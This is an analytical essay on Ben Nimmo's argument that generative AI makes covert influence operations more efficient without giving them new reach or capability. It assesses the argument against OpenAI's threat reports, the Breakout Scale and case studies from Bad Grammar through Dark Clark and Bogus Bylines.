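# Ben Nimmo's view that AI gives influence operations efficiency, not new capability

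## What Nimmo claims and how he measures it

Ben Nimmo is the principal investigator on the OpenAI team that looks for people misusing ChatGPT and the company's other models. He specializes in covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they are after. These operations typically run fake social media accounts or websites that pose as news outlets. Nimmo had spent years exposing them before he turned to AI. According to his biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded talk, he co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, then became the first head of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, and later led global threat intelligence at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He joined OpenAI in early 2024.

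Since May of that year he has argued that generative AI makes operators (the people who run these campaigns) faster and more fluent, but does not solve their main problem, which is getting real people to see and share what they post. Nimmo recalled in the talk that when ChatGPT came out, people feared it would transform influence operations completely.

Nimmo's evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These networks include hackers and scammers as well as propagandists, so it is easy to mistake a finding about one group for a finding about another.

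### The view and its wording

The first full statement of Nimmo's view is OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which covers five operations that the company cut off over three months: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. Their operators had used the models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, proofread, and debug simple code. They produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone. None of the operations relied entirely on AI, and all mixed its output with handwritten posts and memes copied from the internet. As far as OpenAI could tell, its models had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of them.

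That last finding depends on measuring effort separately from effect, because an operation can post more and look busier without gaining any readers. Some of the networks generated replies to their own posts to make threads look active. OpenAI classed this as faked engagement and distinguished it from authentic engagement, meaning likes, shares and replies from real people outside the operation. None of the five operations attracted much authentic engagement.

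Better content can still fail to find readers because, as OpenAI put it, "distribution matters", and text written by AI has to reach people in the same ways as any other text. Nimmo told reporters, in remarks carried by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that operators will struggle if they lack the systems to put content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Distribution here means accounts with real followers, websites that people visit, adverts, friendly media outlets and personal contacts. A language model can write the article, but operators still have to find readers and win their trust.

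According to the May 2024 findings, operators were also as careless as their predecessors, although AI had changed their tools. Some had published the model's refusal messages on social media and on their own websites, evidently without reading them.

Five months later, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported no "meaningful breakthroughs" in operators' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences. It also reported that operators mostly used the models in a middle phase, after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts and before releasing anything to the public. This fits the point about distribution rather well, since operations gain or fail to gain an audience after that phase.

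By October 2025, OpenAI's emphasis had moved from operators' results to their working habits. It wrote that operators were adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. In the talk that accompanied the report, Nimmo called this "evolution rather than revolution." He gave the example of an operation that still runs fake accounts and still needs fake email addresses to register them, but now uses ChatGPT to write the posts that somebody used to type badly.

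He used the same phrase in an interview with EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake republished the interview in February 2026. He argued that a convincing article without a distribution network "reaches no one", and so the core infrastructure of influence operations has not changed. He added that operators who use AI to remove one set of telltale mistakes often introduce another.

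Between May 2024 and early 2026, Nimmo's view grew from a hedged finding about five operations into a general account of how operators adopt new technology. The number of cases also grew, to 40-odd networks, though not all of them were trying to influence politics.

### Three claims in one formula

"Efficiency, not new capability" is a handy summary of all this, but it merges claims that need different evidence.

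One of Nimmo's claims is that AI makes operators more efficient. They do what they could already do, but faster, more cheaply or with fewer errors. Few people dispute this. OpenAI can see what its users ask for, and these operators asked for help with drafting, translation and debugging. The company did not measure the hours or money saved, but it could easily infer the gain from these tasks.

Another claim is that AI content does not by itself bring reach, which means the number and kind of real people outside the operation who see it. The evidence is what investigators find online, such as follower counts, shares and replies. An operation that uses AI and reaches a large public does not refute the claim if something else, such as a newspaper, distributed the content. This makes the claim somewhat hard to test, because every successful operation will have had some kind of distribution. A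 case in which AI secured the distribution, for instance by producing articles good enough for real editors to accept, would count against it. The question became a practical one in October 2026, when OpenAI found, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported, that campaigns to plant stories in established outlets had apparently reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts.

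The remaining claim is that AI has given operators no new capability, meaning that whatever an operation did with AI, it could have done without it at a realistic cost. Of the claims about influence operations, this one has the least support in the reports. OpenAI's October 2024 report uses the phrase "novel capabilities", but about SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group that had asked the models about software vulnerabilities. The company made nearly the same remark about CyberAv3ngers, a group of suspected Iranian hackers. A year later it wrote of "novel offensive capabilities", again about hacking.

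The closest equivalent for an influence operation concerns a small network, probably from China, that OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line". Its operators used ChatGPT much like a search engine, to find online forums and lists of common Tibetan names. This gave them "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability." The claim covers only this network's research, and the words "not necessarily" make it tentative.

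At least one case in the reports suggests that AI can also add capability. A network that OpenAI called A2Z used AI to run a large number of fake accounts in many languages, and the company concluded that it showed "the increased capability that AI usage can give operators". OpenAI reasoned that, before AI, work on that scale would probably have required a large team of trolls, with the expense and risk of leaks that a large team brings. Whether this counts as efficiency or capability depends on who is running the operation. A government that could have hired the team saves money, while a small firm that could never have afforded one can now do work it couldn't do before. The formula treats cost as a matter of degree, but for an operator with little money, cost may determine whether the operation happens at all.

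The claims about efficiency and reach are plainly Nimmo's, but the claim about capability is better read as an extrapolation from them, helped along by language that OpenAI used about hackers. The October 2025 report lists seven authors, with Nimmo first. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, credited the "meaningful breakthroughs" sentence of October 2024 to Nimmo and a colleague, Michael Flossman. When Nimmo made the point aloud that month, in a briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes*, he spoke of operators' ability to build audiences. In the 2025 talk, the interviewer, Jim Sciutto of CNN, said that AI helps such people get faster at things they were already doing, and presented this as something Nimmo likes to say. Nimmo's own answer was about workflows and evolution. None of these remarks asserts outright that influence operators have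 gained no new capability, and "evolution" leaves room for new capabilities to arrive gradually.

### The Breakout Scale

To say that an operation failed to reach people, one needs some measure of reach. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, proposed the one that OpenAI now uses. The difficulty he started from is that outside investigators rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, and that even those who run influence operations find their own impact hard to measure. So the scale relies only on evidence that other people can observe and check, and that is available from the moment a post goes up. Investigators ask how many platforms the content appears on, how many communities it reaches, and whether anyone carries it beyond social media. The answers sort operations into six categories:

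1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

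None of the five operations of May 2024 scored above 2. In October 2024 OpenAI put all the election-related operations it had disrupted that year in Category 2. The highest score in that report went to a hoax about AI. Someone had posted on X what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose credits for an OpenAI model had run out, but had apparently written the message by hand. The original post got five reposts and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, reached other platforms and prompted inquiries from journalists, which placed the hoax at the top of Category 3. If mainstream media had then amplified it, it would have reached Category 4.

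As the hoax shows, the scale gives more weight to whether content moves from one audience to another than to how many people see it. In 2025 OpenAI rated a Russian operation called Stop News at Category 2, although its videos had drawn some 255,000 views on YouTube, because there was no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. A rating can also be mistaken. A year earlier OpenAI had placed Stop News in Category 3, largely because several local organizations seemed to have agreed to partnerships with its websites. OpenAI lowered the score after the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add the announcements to other people's sites.

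Category 6 is unusual because a call for violence is enough to put an operation there, even if nobody acts on it. The top of the scale therefore combines the effect an operation has had with the danger it poses.

The scale's larger omission, which is deliberate, is that it does not measure whether anyone changed their mind or behavior. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presented this as the scale's practical advantage, since such changes are so hard to observe. A Category 4 rating shows that newspapers repeated a story but not whether readers believed it, and the few people who saw content from a low-rated operation may still have been persuaded by it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related objection that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but fits poorly those that work by building relationships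 or settling into a community. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had asked for additional measures on the same grounds in April 2025.

Another limit of the scale is that it rates an operation as a whole and does not isolate what AI contributed. A Category 2 rating for an operation that used AI shows that AI was not enough to make it break out. It does not show whether the operation would have done worse without AI, or whether the operators gained a capability. The scale can therefore support Nimmo's claim about reach, but his other two claims need other evidence.

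### Faster investigators, and Nimmo's own warnings

Nimmo also claims that AI makes investigators faster. In May 2024 OpenAI said that its AI tools had cut investigations from weeks or months to days. By October, Nimmo told reporters, some steps of analysis took minutes instead of days, and AI had helped discover some of the operations. He told EUvsDisinfo that earlier in his career he spent hours going through social media accounts by hand to count types of post and note the language and behavior. AI does the same analysis roughly 100 times faster, by his estimate, and people still verify the results. These figures measure the speed of particular tasks, not the share of all operations that investigators catch.

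In The Washington Post's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn't trust kettles in US hotels*, Nimmo said that if there is an AI revolution going on, it is in the ability to scale up investigative analysis. He calls the change for operators an evolution, though the Post pointed out that they have the same technology. The two judgments are consistent if investigators and operators have different bottlenecks. Analysis takes up much of an investigator's time, and AI speeds it up, while an operator's bottleneck is distribution.

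Nimmo also thinks that new tools tend to expose the people who use them. His favorite example dates from 2019, when operators began to use AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Investigators were alarmed for about a week because they could no longer trace a profile picture to a stolen photograph. Then they noticed that the eyes were in the same position in every picture, and one of them built a tool to find such faces in bulk.

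When the May 2024 report came out, Nimmo still warned that operations that had got nowhere for years could suddenly break out if nobody was looking for them. "This is not the time for complacency," he said in remarks carried by KQED. His scale helps explain the risk, because an operation enters Categories 4 and 5 when a journalist, politician or celebrity picks up its material. He had already urged such people in 2020 to learn how operators might target them. A long run of failure is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt, since one careless editor may be enough for it to succeed.

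Nimmo's judgment applied to operations as of the October 2025 talk, where he said operators were "still in a stage of evolution" but their tools were changing very quickly. The operations he saw in early 2024 had worked only with text. By the second half of that year some were also generating images, and by 2025 they were combining models from several companies, using ChatGPT to write the script and apparently another company's software to make the video.

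## What AI did for operations that found little audience

Since 2024, OpenAI has described many influence operations that used AI at almost every step, and most reached hardly anyone. These operations are the best evidence for Nimmo's view, because if AI alone could bring an operation an audience, the effect should be easiest to find in them. Some support his view much better than others.

### Comments in bulk

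Bad Grammar, a Russian operation on the messaging app Telegram, is a clear example. According to OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024), the operators first used its models to debug code, apparently for posting to Telegram automatically. They then generated comments in Russian and English replying to particular posts, and at least a dozen accounts posted them. For the English comments, they invented Americans from both sides of politics, and sometimes two of them argued opposite views under the same post.

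AI had done the writing and helped build the tools for posting, but very few of the comments drew a like or a reply. They also didn't drown out other users, if that was the aim, because they were usually a minority of the replies under any post. One of the three channels that the operators replied to most claimed to belong to a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already reported that it came from Iran. In private messages, the operators seem to have been chatting with a cryptocurrency scammer. OpenAI put the operation in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

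Bad Grammar was among the operations that posted the model's refusal messages, according to OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), so any attentive reader could tell that AI had written the text. Operators were spamming comment sections with little success long before generative AI, so Bad Grammar mainly shows that AI made such spam easier to produce but no more effective.

A year later, ChatGPT users in the Philippines tried something similar with more planning. OpenAI linked them to a marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc., and named the operation High Five. They had ChatGPT analyze social media posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies, and write large batches of comments on each theme, typically ten words or fewer. Most praised President Ferdinand Marcos or criticized Vice-President Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts, typically with ten or fewer followers,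 posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran. Other fake accounts posted them on Facebook under reports by mainstream news outlets.

OpenAI estimated that the comments numbered at least in the thousands. None that it found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The operators' prompts show that they wanted to flood Facebook comment sections, but genuine comments far outnumbered theirs. For one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, they generated several hundred comments, while the post received about 23,000.

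High Five's Category 2 rating depends partly on how one interprets its view counts. Its TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. OpenAI advised caution about these figures because so many of the comments were fake. If many of those views were real, the operation reached people through its videos. OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT had made them.

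An operation can also have effects that likes and replies don't measure. In Rwanda in 2024, a network used ChatGPT to write thousands of tweets supporting the ruling party. Engagement was equally low, but the network's hashtags sometimes appeared among the country's top ten trends on X. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, was promoting one of the same hashtags. OpenAI concluded that it could not determine from public evidence how much the AI text had contributed to the trending.

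Sneer Review, an operation that probably came from China, used AI to fake engagement. Its operators generated both a post and the replies to it. They also generated a larger number of comments for a TikTok video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticized Chinese investment in Balochistan, of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the operators had generated for the video, which displayed 199, so the operators had apparently written most of the discussion that a visitor would have seen.

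Other figures for Sneer Review look more impressive. Two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and tweets by the main account typically had around 10,000 views. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3 if these figures were authentic, and lower if the likes and views were as fake as the comments. It's hard to count the operation as a clear failure, and it supports Nimmo's claim about reach less well if the figures are real.

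In a report carried by GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, Nimmo said of the June 2025 cases that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes." He also said that OpenAI had disrupted most of the operations early. That somewhat weakens the cases as evidence for his view, since an operation may have few followers because it is new.

### More ambitious content

AI may help an operation more with content that people might choose to watch than with short comments. Stop News, the Russian operation whose rating OpenAI later lowered, made a serious attempt at such content. In 2024 it illustrated its articles and tweets with bright, often cartoonish pictures from OpenAI's image model, but few people responded. By 2025 it had moved on to video.

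The operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and asked for video scripts, then had it translate the scripts into French and add descriptions and hashtags to help people find the videos. For the most elaborate videos, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a prompt for each, apparently for use with another company's video model. On some of the operation's channels, an AI-generated newsreader presented the result.

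This was far more elaborate than anything in the May 2024 report, yet OpenAI found that the operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025. None of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader's TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers and averaged 105 likes a video, with views ranging from 87 to 63,300.

Stop News lost its Category 3 rating when its partnerships were exposed as fictitious. They had been the only part of the operation that looked like a way to reach real communities. OpenAI had originally listed a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California among the supposed partners. Without them, Stop News had very little distribution for the large amount of content it produced.

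Two campaigns from China also found little audience in 2026, when the models were stronger. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one, "Data Center Bandwagon", whose operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to make comments and comic strips about data centers driving up household electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins. The operators of the other, "Tech and Tariffs", generated comments and cartoons against American trade and technology policy. They asked that the cartoons show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping.

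Most of the posts that OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs Category 1 and reported no meaningful breakout for the data center campaign either. Few people saw the data center posts, though many might have agreed with them. In Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, Nimmo said that "the debate existed already", and the article cited a poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centers in their area.

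OpenAI had a reason to make the campaigns look dangerous, because it depends on data centers and because accounts connected to Tech and Tariffs had spread a false story about stolen ChatGPT data. That makes the low rating more believable. But OpenAI always has a reason to report that its product is of little use to propagandists.

### The hoax that beat them all

In OpenAI's October 2024 report, the deception with the widest reach was an error message from a supposed Russian troll, written by a person, not AI. The owner of the X account that posted it, who was probably in the United States, had been using OpenAI's models to pick arguments with strangers about motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the earth is flat. The owner mostly instructed the models to be argumentative.

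The handmade post was a poor forgery. Its code snippet was invalid and contained the wrong model name. OpenAI thought the post spread partly because people already believed that Russian trolls could be laughably inept and enjoyed the joke.

This is the closest these reports come to comparing AI text and human text from the same account, and the human text did better. But it is only an anecdote. OpenAI investigated the post because it had gone viral, and a hoax about Russian trolls was always likely to spread further than a quarrel about motorcycles. The case does show that a deceptive post can spread widely without AI if it gives people a reason to share it.

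### Fish Food: one prompt, six tweets

Most of the failed operations posted dull comments from new accounts that nobody followed, so it is difficult to say which weakness mattered most. An operation that OpenAI called Fish Food makes it easier to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the accounts that posted it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) linked the Fish Food operation to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. Its ChatGPT users wrote and translated posts for accounts that openly carried the Rybar brand. The main user also generated batches of English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

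On at least one occasion, this user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. These are the figures for the most viewed and the least viewed:

| | Most viewed tweet | Least viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers on January 26, 2026 | over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | about 25 | about 7 |

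The figures come from OpenAI, except for the last row, which is simple division. One tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as the other. Both came from the same model, user and prompt, so AI authorship cannot explain the gap, but the accounts differed enormously. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was more likely than the use of AI to have determined whether people saw a tweet. This illustrates Nimmo's argument about distribution, since an operator can get seven tweets from one prompt but not an account with 600,000 followers.

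Rybar's own business plans support this, because much of what it hoped to charge for was access to an audience. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services the network could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, paying for articles in French-language media and supplying a network of accounts to amplify content. The user also worked on proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so they may never have gone beyond a sales pitch.

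Follower counts do not fully explain the gap in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but it also got more than three times as many views per follower. Differences in wording or timing, or reposts by other accounts, might account for that. OpenAI gave follower counts for only two of the six accounts, so readers cannot check whether the other four fit the pattern. Differences between accounts also cannot explain why, on a single TikTok channel, one video with the Stop News newsreader got 63,300 views and another got 87.

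The more serious limitation is that AI wrote all six tweets, so comparing them can show that accounts matter but not how much AI helped or hurt. If ChatGPT's wording had doubled every tweet's views, then without it the most viewed tweet would have had about 75,000 views and the least viewed about 28, and the ratio between them would have been the same. The ratio would also be the same if the wording had halved the views.

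To find that out, someone would need human-written tweets on the same subject from the same accounts, ideally with the texts randomly assigned to accounts and posting times. They would also need far more than six tweets, because views vary so much from one post to the next. OpenAI wrote only that AI-generated content "on its own" did not appear to have been decisive, which leaves room for a smaller effect.

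AI might also help an operation gain followers. An account that always has something new to say may grow faster than one whose owner runs out of ideas, and no one can tell from a single day's follower count whether AI-generated text contributed to it. Fish Food was not one of the failures. In that operation, AI supplied text to a network that already had an audience, since Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel had some 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI rated the operation at the top end of Category 3, although it saw no mainstream news outlet pick up the content.

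### Operators' paperwork

Operators also use AI for office work, which has let investigators see paperwork they seldom saw before. The people behind Sneer Review asked ChatGPT to write what looked like a performance review of their own operation. It listed timelines, target platforms and routine chores, such as logging into each account to check that it worked. OpenAI compared the document with the accounts' online activity and found a close match. High Five's operators had ChatGPT draft sales pitches that mentioned their five TikTok channels, which investigators then identified.

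The operators of Data Center Bandwagon even asked ChatGPT to polish reports on how to avoid getting caught, covering believable personas, backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from noticing that the accounts were working together. OpenAI could read all of these reports, and it had already learned of the much larger Chinese effort from status reports that another user wanted edited, whose author called the effort "cyber special operations".

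Using AI to save time on paperwork therefore also makes an operation easier to expose. OpenAI made this point about a different kind of deception, a suspected North Korean scheme to get people hired for remote IT jobs under false identities. It said that building AI into every step probably made the schemers more efficient, but "it also increased their exposure." Even modest use of AI can reveal a lot about an operation. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts led to a sham research institute, most of whose website content did not come from ChatGPT. One of the operators also drew attention to a set of Telegram channels by repeatedly asking ChatGPT for Russian summaries of their activity.

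Internal reports are weak evidence of success until investigators find the posts or articles they describe, because people writing to their bosses or clients have an incentive to exaggerate. Investigators also lose this source of evidence when operators run a model on their own computers, where no AI company can see the prompts.

By October 2026, one group of Russian operators was using ChatGPT mainly for reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports helped expose campaigns that, NPR noted, had not previously been attributed to Russia. The operation described in the reports was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted.

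## The operations of 2026 that reached the public

OpenAI named this Russian operation Dark Clark. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes it alongside an Iranian operation called Bogus Bylines, which OpenAI rated 4. Only Dark Clark's rating of 5 was new. OpenAI had given a 4 to two operations in February 2026 and to another a year earlier, although *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) said this was the first time OpenAI had reported high-impact campaigns. Operations that used AI had therefore been getting into real news outlets for some time. Nimmo's view depends on whether AI got them there, made it easier, or had little to do with it.

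### Articles on real news sites

OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes the oldest of these cases, in which operators, probably in China, had ChatGPT translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them. The articles focused on homelessness, drugs and political violence in the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the day the operators generated them. One site labeled its article as sponsored, and the operators had also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization. AI produced the Spanish text quickly, but the operators seem to have paid for at least some of the articles to be published. OpenAI based its rating on the sites' wide readership and could not tell how many people had read the articles.

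It is harder to say how the two operations of February 2026 got into the news. One of them, Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian under arrest in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Its ChatGPT users, very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay among other places, translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and then generated comments on them. The Pakistani part of the network had a link to a for-hire actor, and one set of instructions required 20 posts a day from every fake account. The operation's name comes from its campaign against the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru" in an article. Complaints about the article appeared under the magazine's posts about music.

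Hardly anyone responded on social media. The operation's Facebook pages, most of which posed as local news outlets, usually had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. But some Argentinian news sites ran its articles, so OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4. The company could not confirm how the operators had submitted the articles or why the sites accepted them. Good Spanish may have helped, but so might a payment or a friendly contact.

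The other operation, No Bell, centered on one ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, whose user passed on edits and feedback from a manager. The operation is named after an article proposing the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user wanted to publish the article to antagonize Donald Trump's team. African news websites ran the operation's long commentaries, many under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research database or the university's library, and the author photo matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The byline appeared on 53 articles online, including at least one in South Africa's Sunday Independent. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, while three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI gave No Bell the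 same rating as Trolling Stone, for the same reason.

Inventing an expert and using someone else's photograph does not require AI. Fluent English presumably made Godsin more believable, but at least one outlet did not require it. The user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In one article somebody had simply deleted them, which left the text garbled, and a Ghanaian website published it anyway. That website would probably have accepted a clumsy human draft too.

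### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a sham research institute that called itself an "expert community" and gave an address in Israel. It published an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. The ChatGPT users who promoted it were very likely in Russia. They generated posts that linked to the institute's articles, and they generated replies to real people on Substack, a newsletter platform, typically asking them to follow the institute. They also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and wrote German posts for one of them, "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck").

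The institute copied most of its apparent scholarship. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. A paper on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and Fortune (2026) found that it also included people who had died before the institute existed. One listed author learned of the site only when Fortune called. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

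Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence community's center on foreign influence, thinks AI mattered here even though the posts reached few people. She wrote in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. The institute's website supports this, because its articles did not come from ChatGPT and still contained such mistakes. One called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", leaving the Slavic word for a traffic light untranslated. But the summary above Brandt's article overstates ChatGPT's role by crediting it with building the institute, including its papers and index. OpenAI found that its models had written neither the articles nor the reports based on the index.

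OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT is unlikely to explain most of that following, because it made the channels' logos but, as far as OpenAI reported, wrote posts for only one of them. Brandt's view that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations is close to Nimmo's.

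### Dark Clark

Dark Clark also ran a research body, the Social Research Center, but this one employed real researchers. It described itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Posing as a manager named "Mia Clark", the operators hired, paid and directed staff in Latin America (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the center and concluded that the staff had written most of its content in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

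OpenAI called this its "most complex attempt to run a front identity" so far, but also said it resembled a 2020 Russian operation that had posed as an independent news outlet. The center relied on paying people and using a false name, both of which Russian operators could do long before ChatGPT.

The operation got its Category 5 rating because of a hoax about a school event. The operators claimed in internal reports that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima from a fake address, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school held such an event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by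 suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera should be banned from entering Poland. NPR reported that this politician's public response made the operation the widest-reaching that OpenAI had seen. If Poland had imposed such a ban, the operation would have met the definition of Category 6.

AI looks incidental to this episode. NPR, Bot Mutiny and Lautman all describe the emails, but none says that ChatGPT wrote them, and a competent Spanish speaker could have written them in an afternoon. The hoax worked because schools tend to do what an education authority tells them, and because Bandera's name still angers many Poles. The operation's highest rating is thus based on the part where AI's role is least apparent.

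AI had a clearer role in some of the other fakes. OpenAI said that generating fake material was a minority of the operators' workload, and Antoniuk reports that they used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for the scripts of audio recordings. Johnson describes two recordings. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

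ChatGPT probably wrote both scripts, though neither Antoniuk nor Johnson explains how the operators made the voices. An actor could have played the water company employee, since few listeners would know the employee's voice. A convincing imitation of a particular consul is harder to produce without voice-cloning software, so the consul recording is more likely to be something the operators could not easily have made before. The water hoax had the more visible effect, but a rumor about the taps running dry hardly needs good writing when a city is already in turmoil.

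Johnson also mentions a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The news outlet Lupa Media reported on the video in March. It's unclear whether AI was used to make it.

In their internal reports, the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI checked their claims about Peru against press stories before accepting them. They also took credit for activities that investigators had linked to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin. One was an invented story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. If it was, the operators may have had far better distribution than OpenAI could see from their ChatGPT accounts. An investigation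 by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, summarized by Lautman, found that Politology recruited journalists and paid local outlets to run stories.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation is the hardest of these cases for Nimmo's view. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft the emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that the articles became more frequent after war broke out between the two countries.

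One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. Instagram listed the account as based in Iran, and X showed that it connected through an Android app from West Asia. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify one.

The same operators generated social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments 2 and the articles 4. As with the Fish Food tweets, a group using one company's models got very different results depending on where its text appeared.

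Nimmo's view predicts this result, since the articles reached people through outlets that already had readers, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI wrote that both October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. Across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years, it saw the same advantage in planting stories with outlets that already had readers.

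Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, drew a different lesson from the Iranian case. He told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, much as office workers do, and that doing so had helped get them caught. For the Iranians, however, AI was valuable "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A few years ago, he said, an Iranian operation like this "would have struggled a lot more with that".

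On both readings, the outlets provided the audience and AI improved the English. They differ on how the operators got access to the outlets. If an editor accepts an article because ChatGPT made it read like the work of an American freelancer, then AI has helped to secure the distribution. The pitch emails make this more plausible. In 2024 OpenAI had found that operators mostly used its models before releasing anything to the public, but here ChatGPT was also drafting emails meant to persuade editors to publish, which are part of the release.

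How far this supports Linvill depends on how many of the articles an editor judged. Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication, so those posts are not evidence that the prose was good. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is better evidence. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR. It has since taken down their author pages, and it did not answer NPR's request for comment. The operation's total of almost 100 articles over 16 months, including syndicated copies, is about six a month. A few human writers could keep up that pace, so if AI made a decisive difference, it was in the quality of the English rather than the number of articles.

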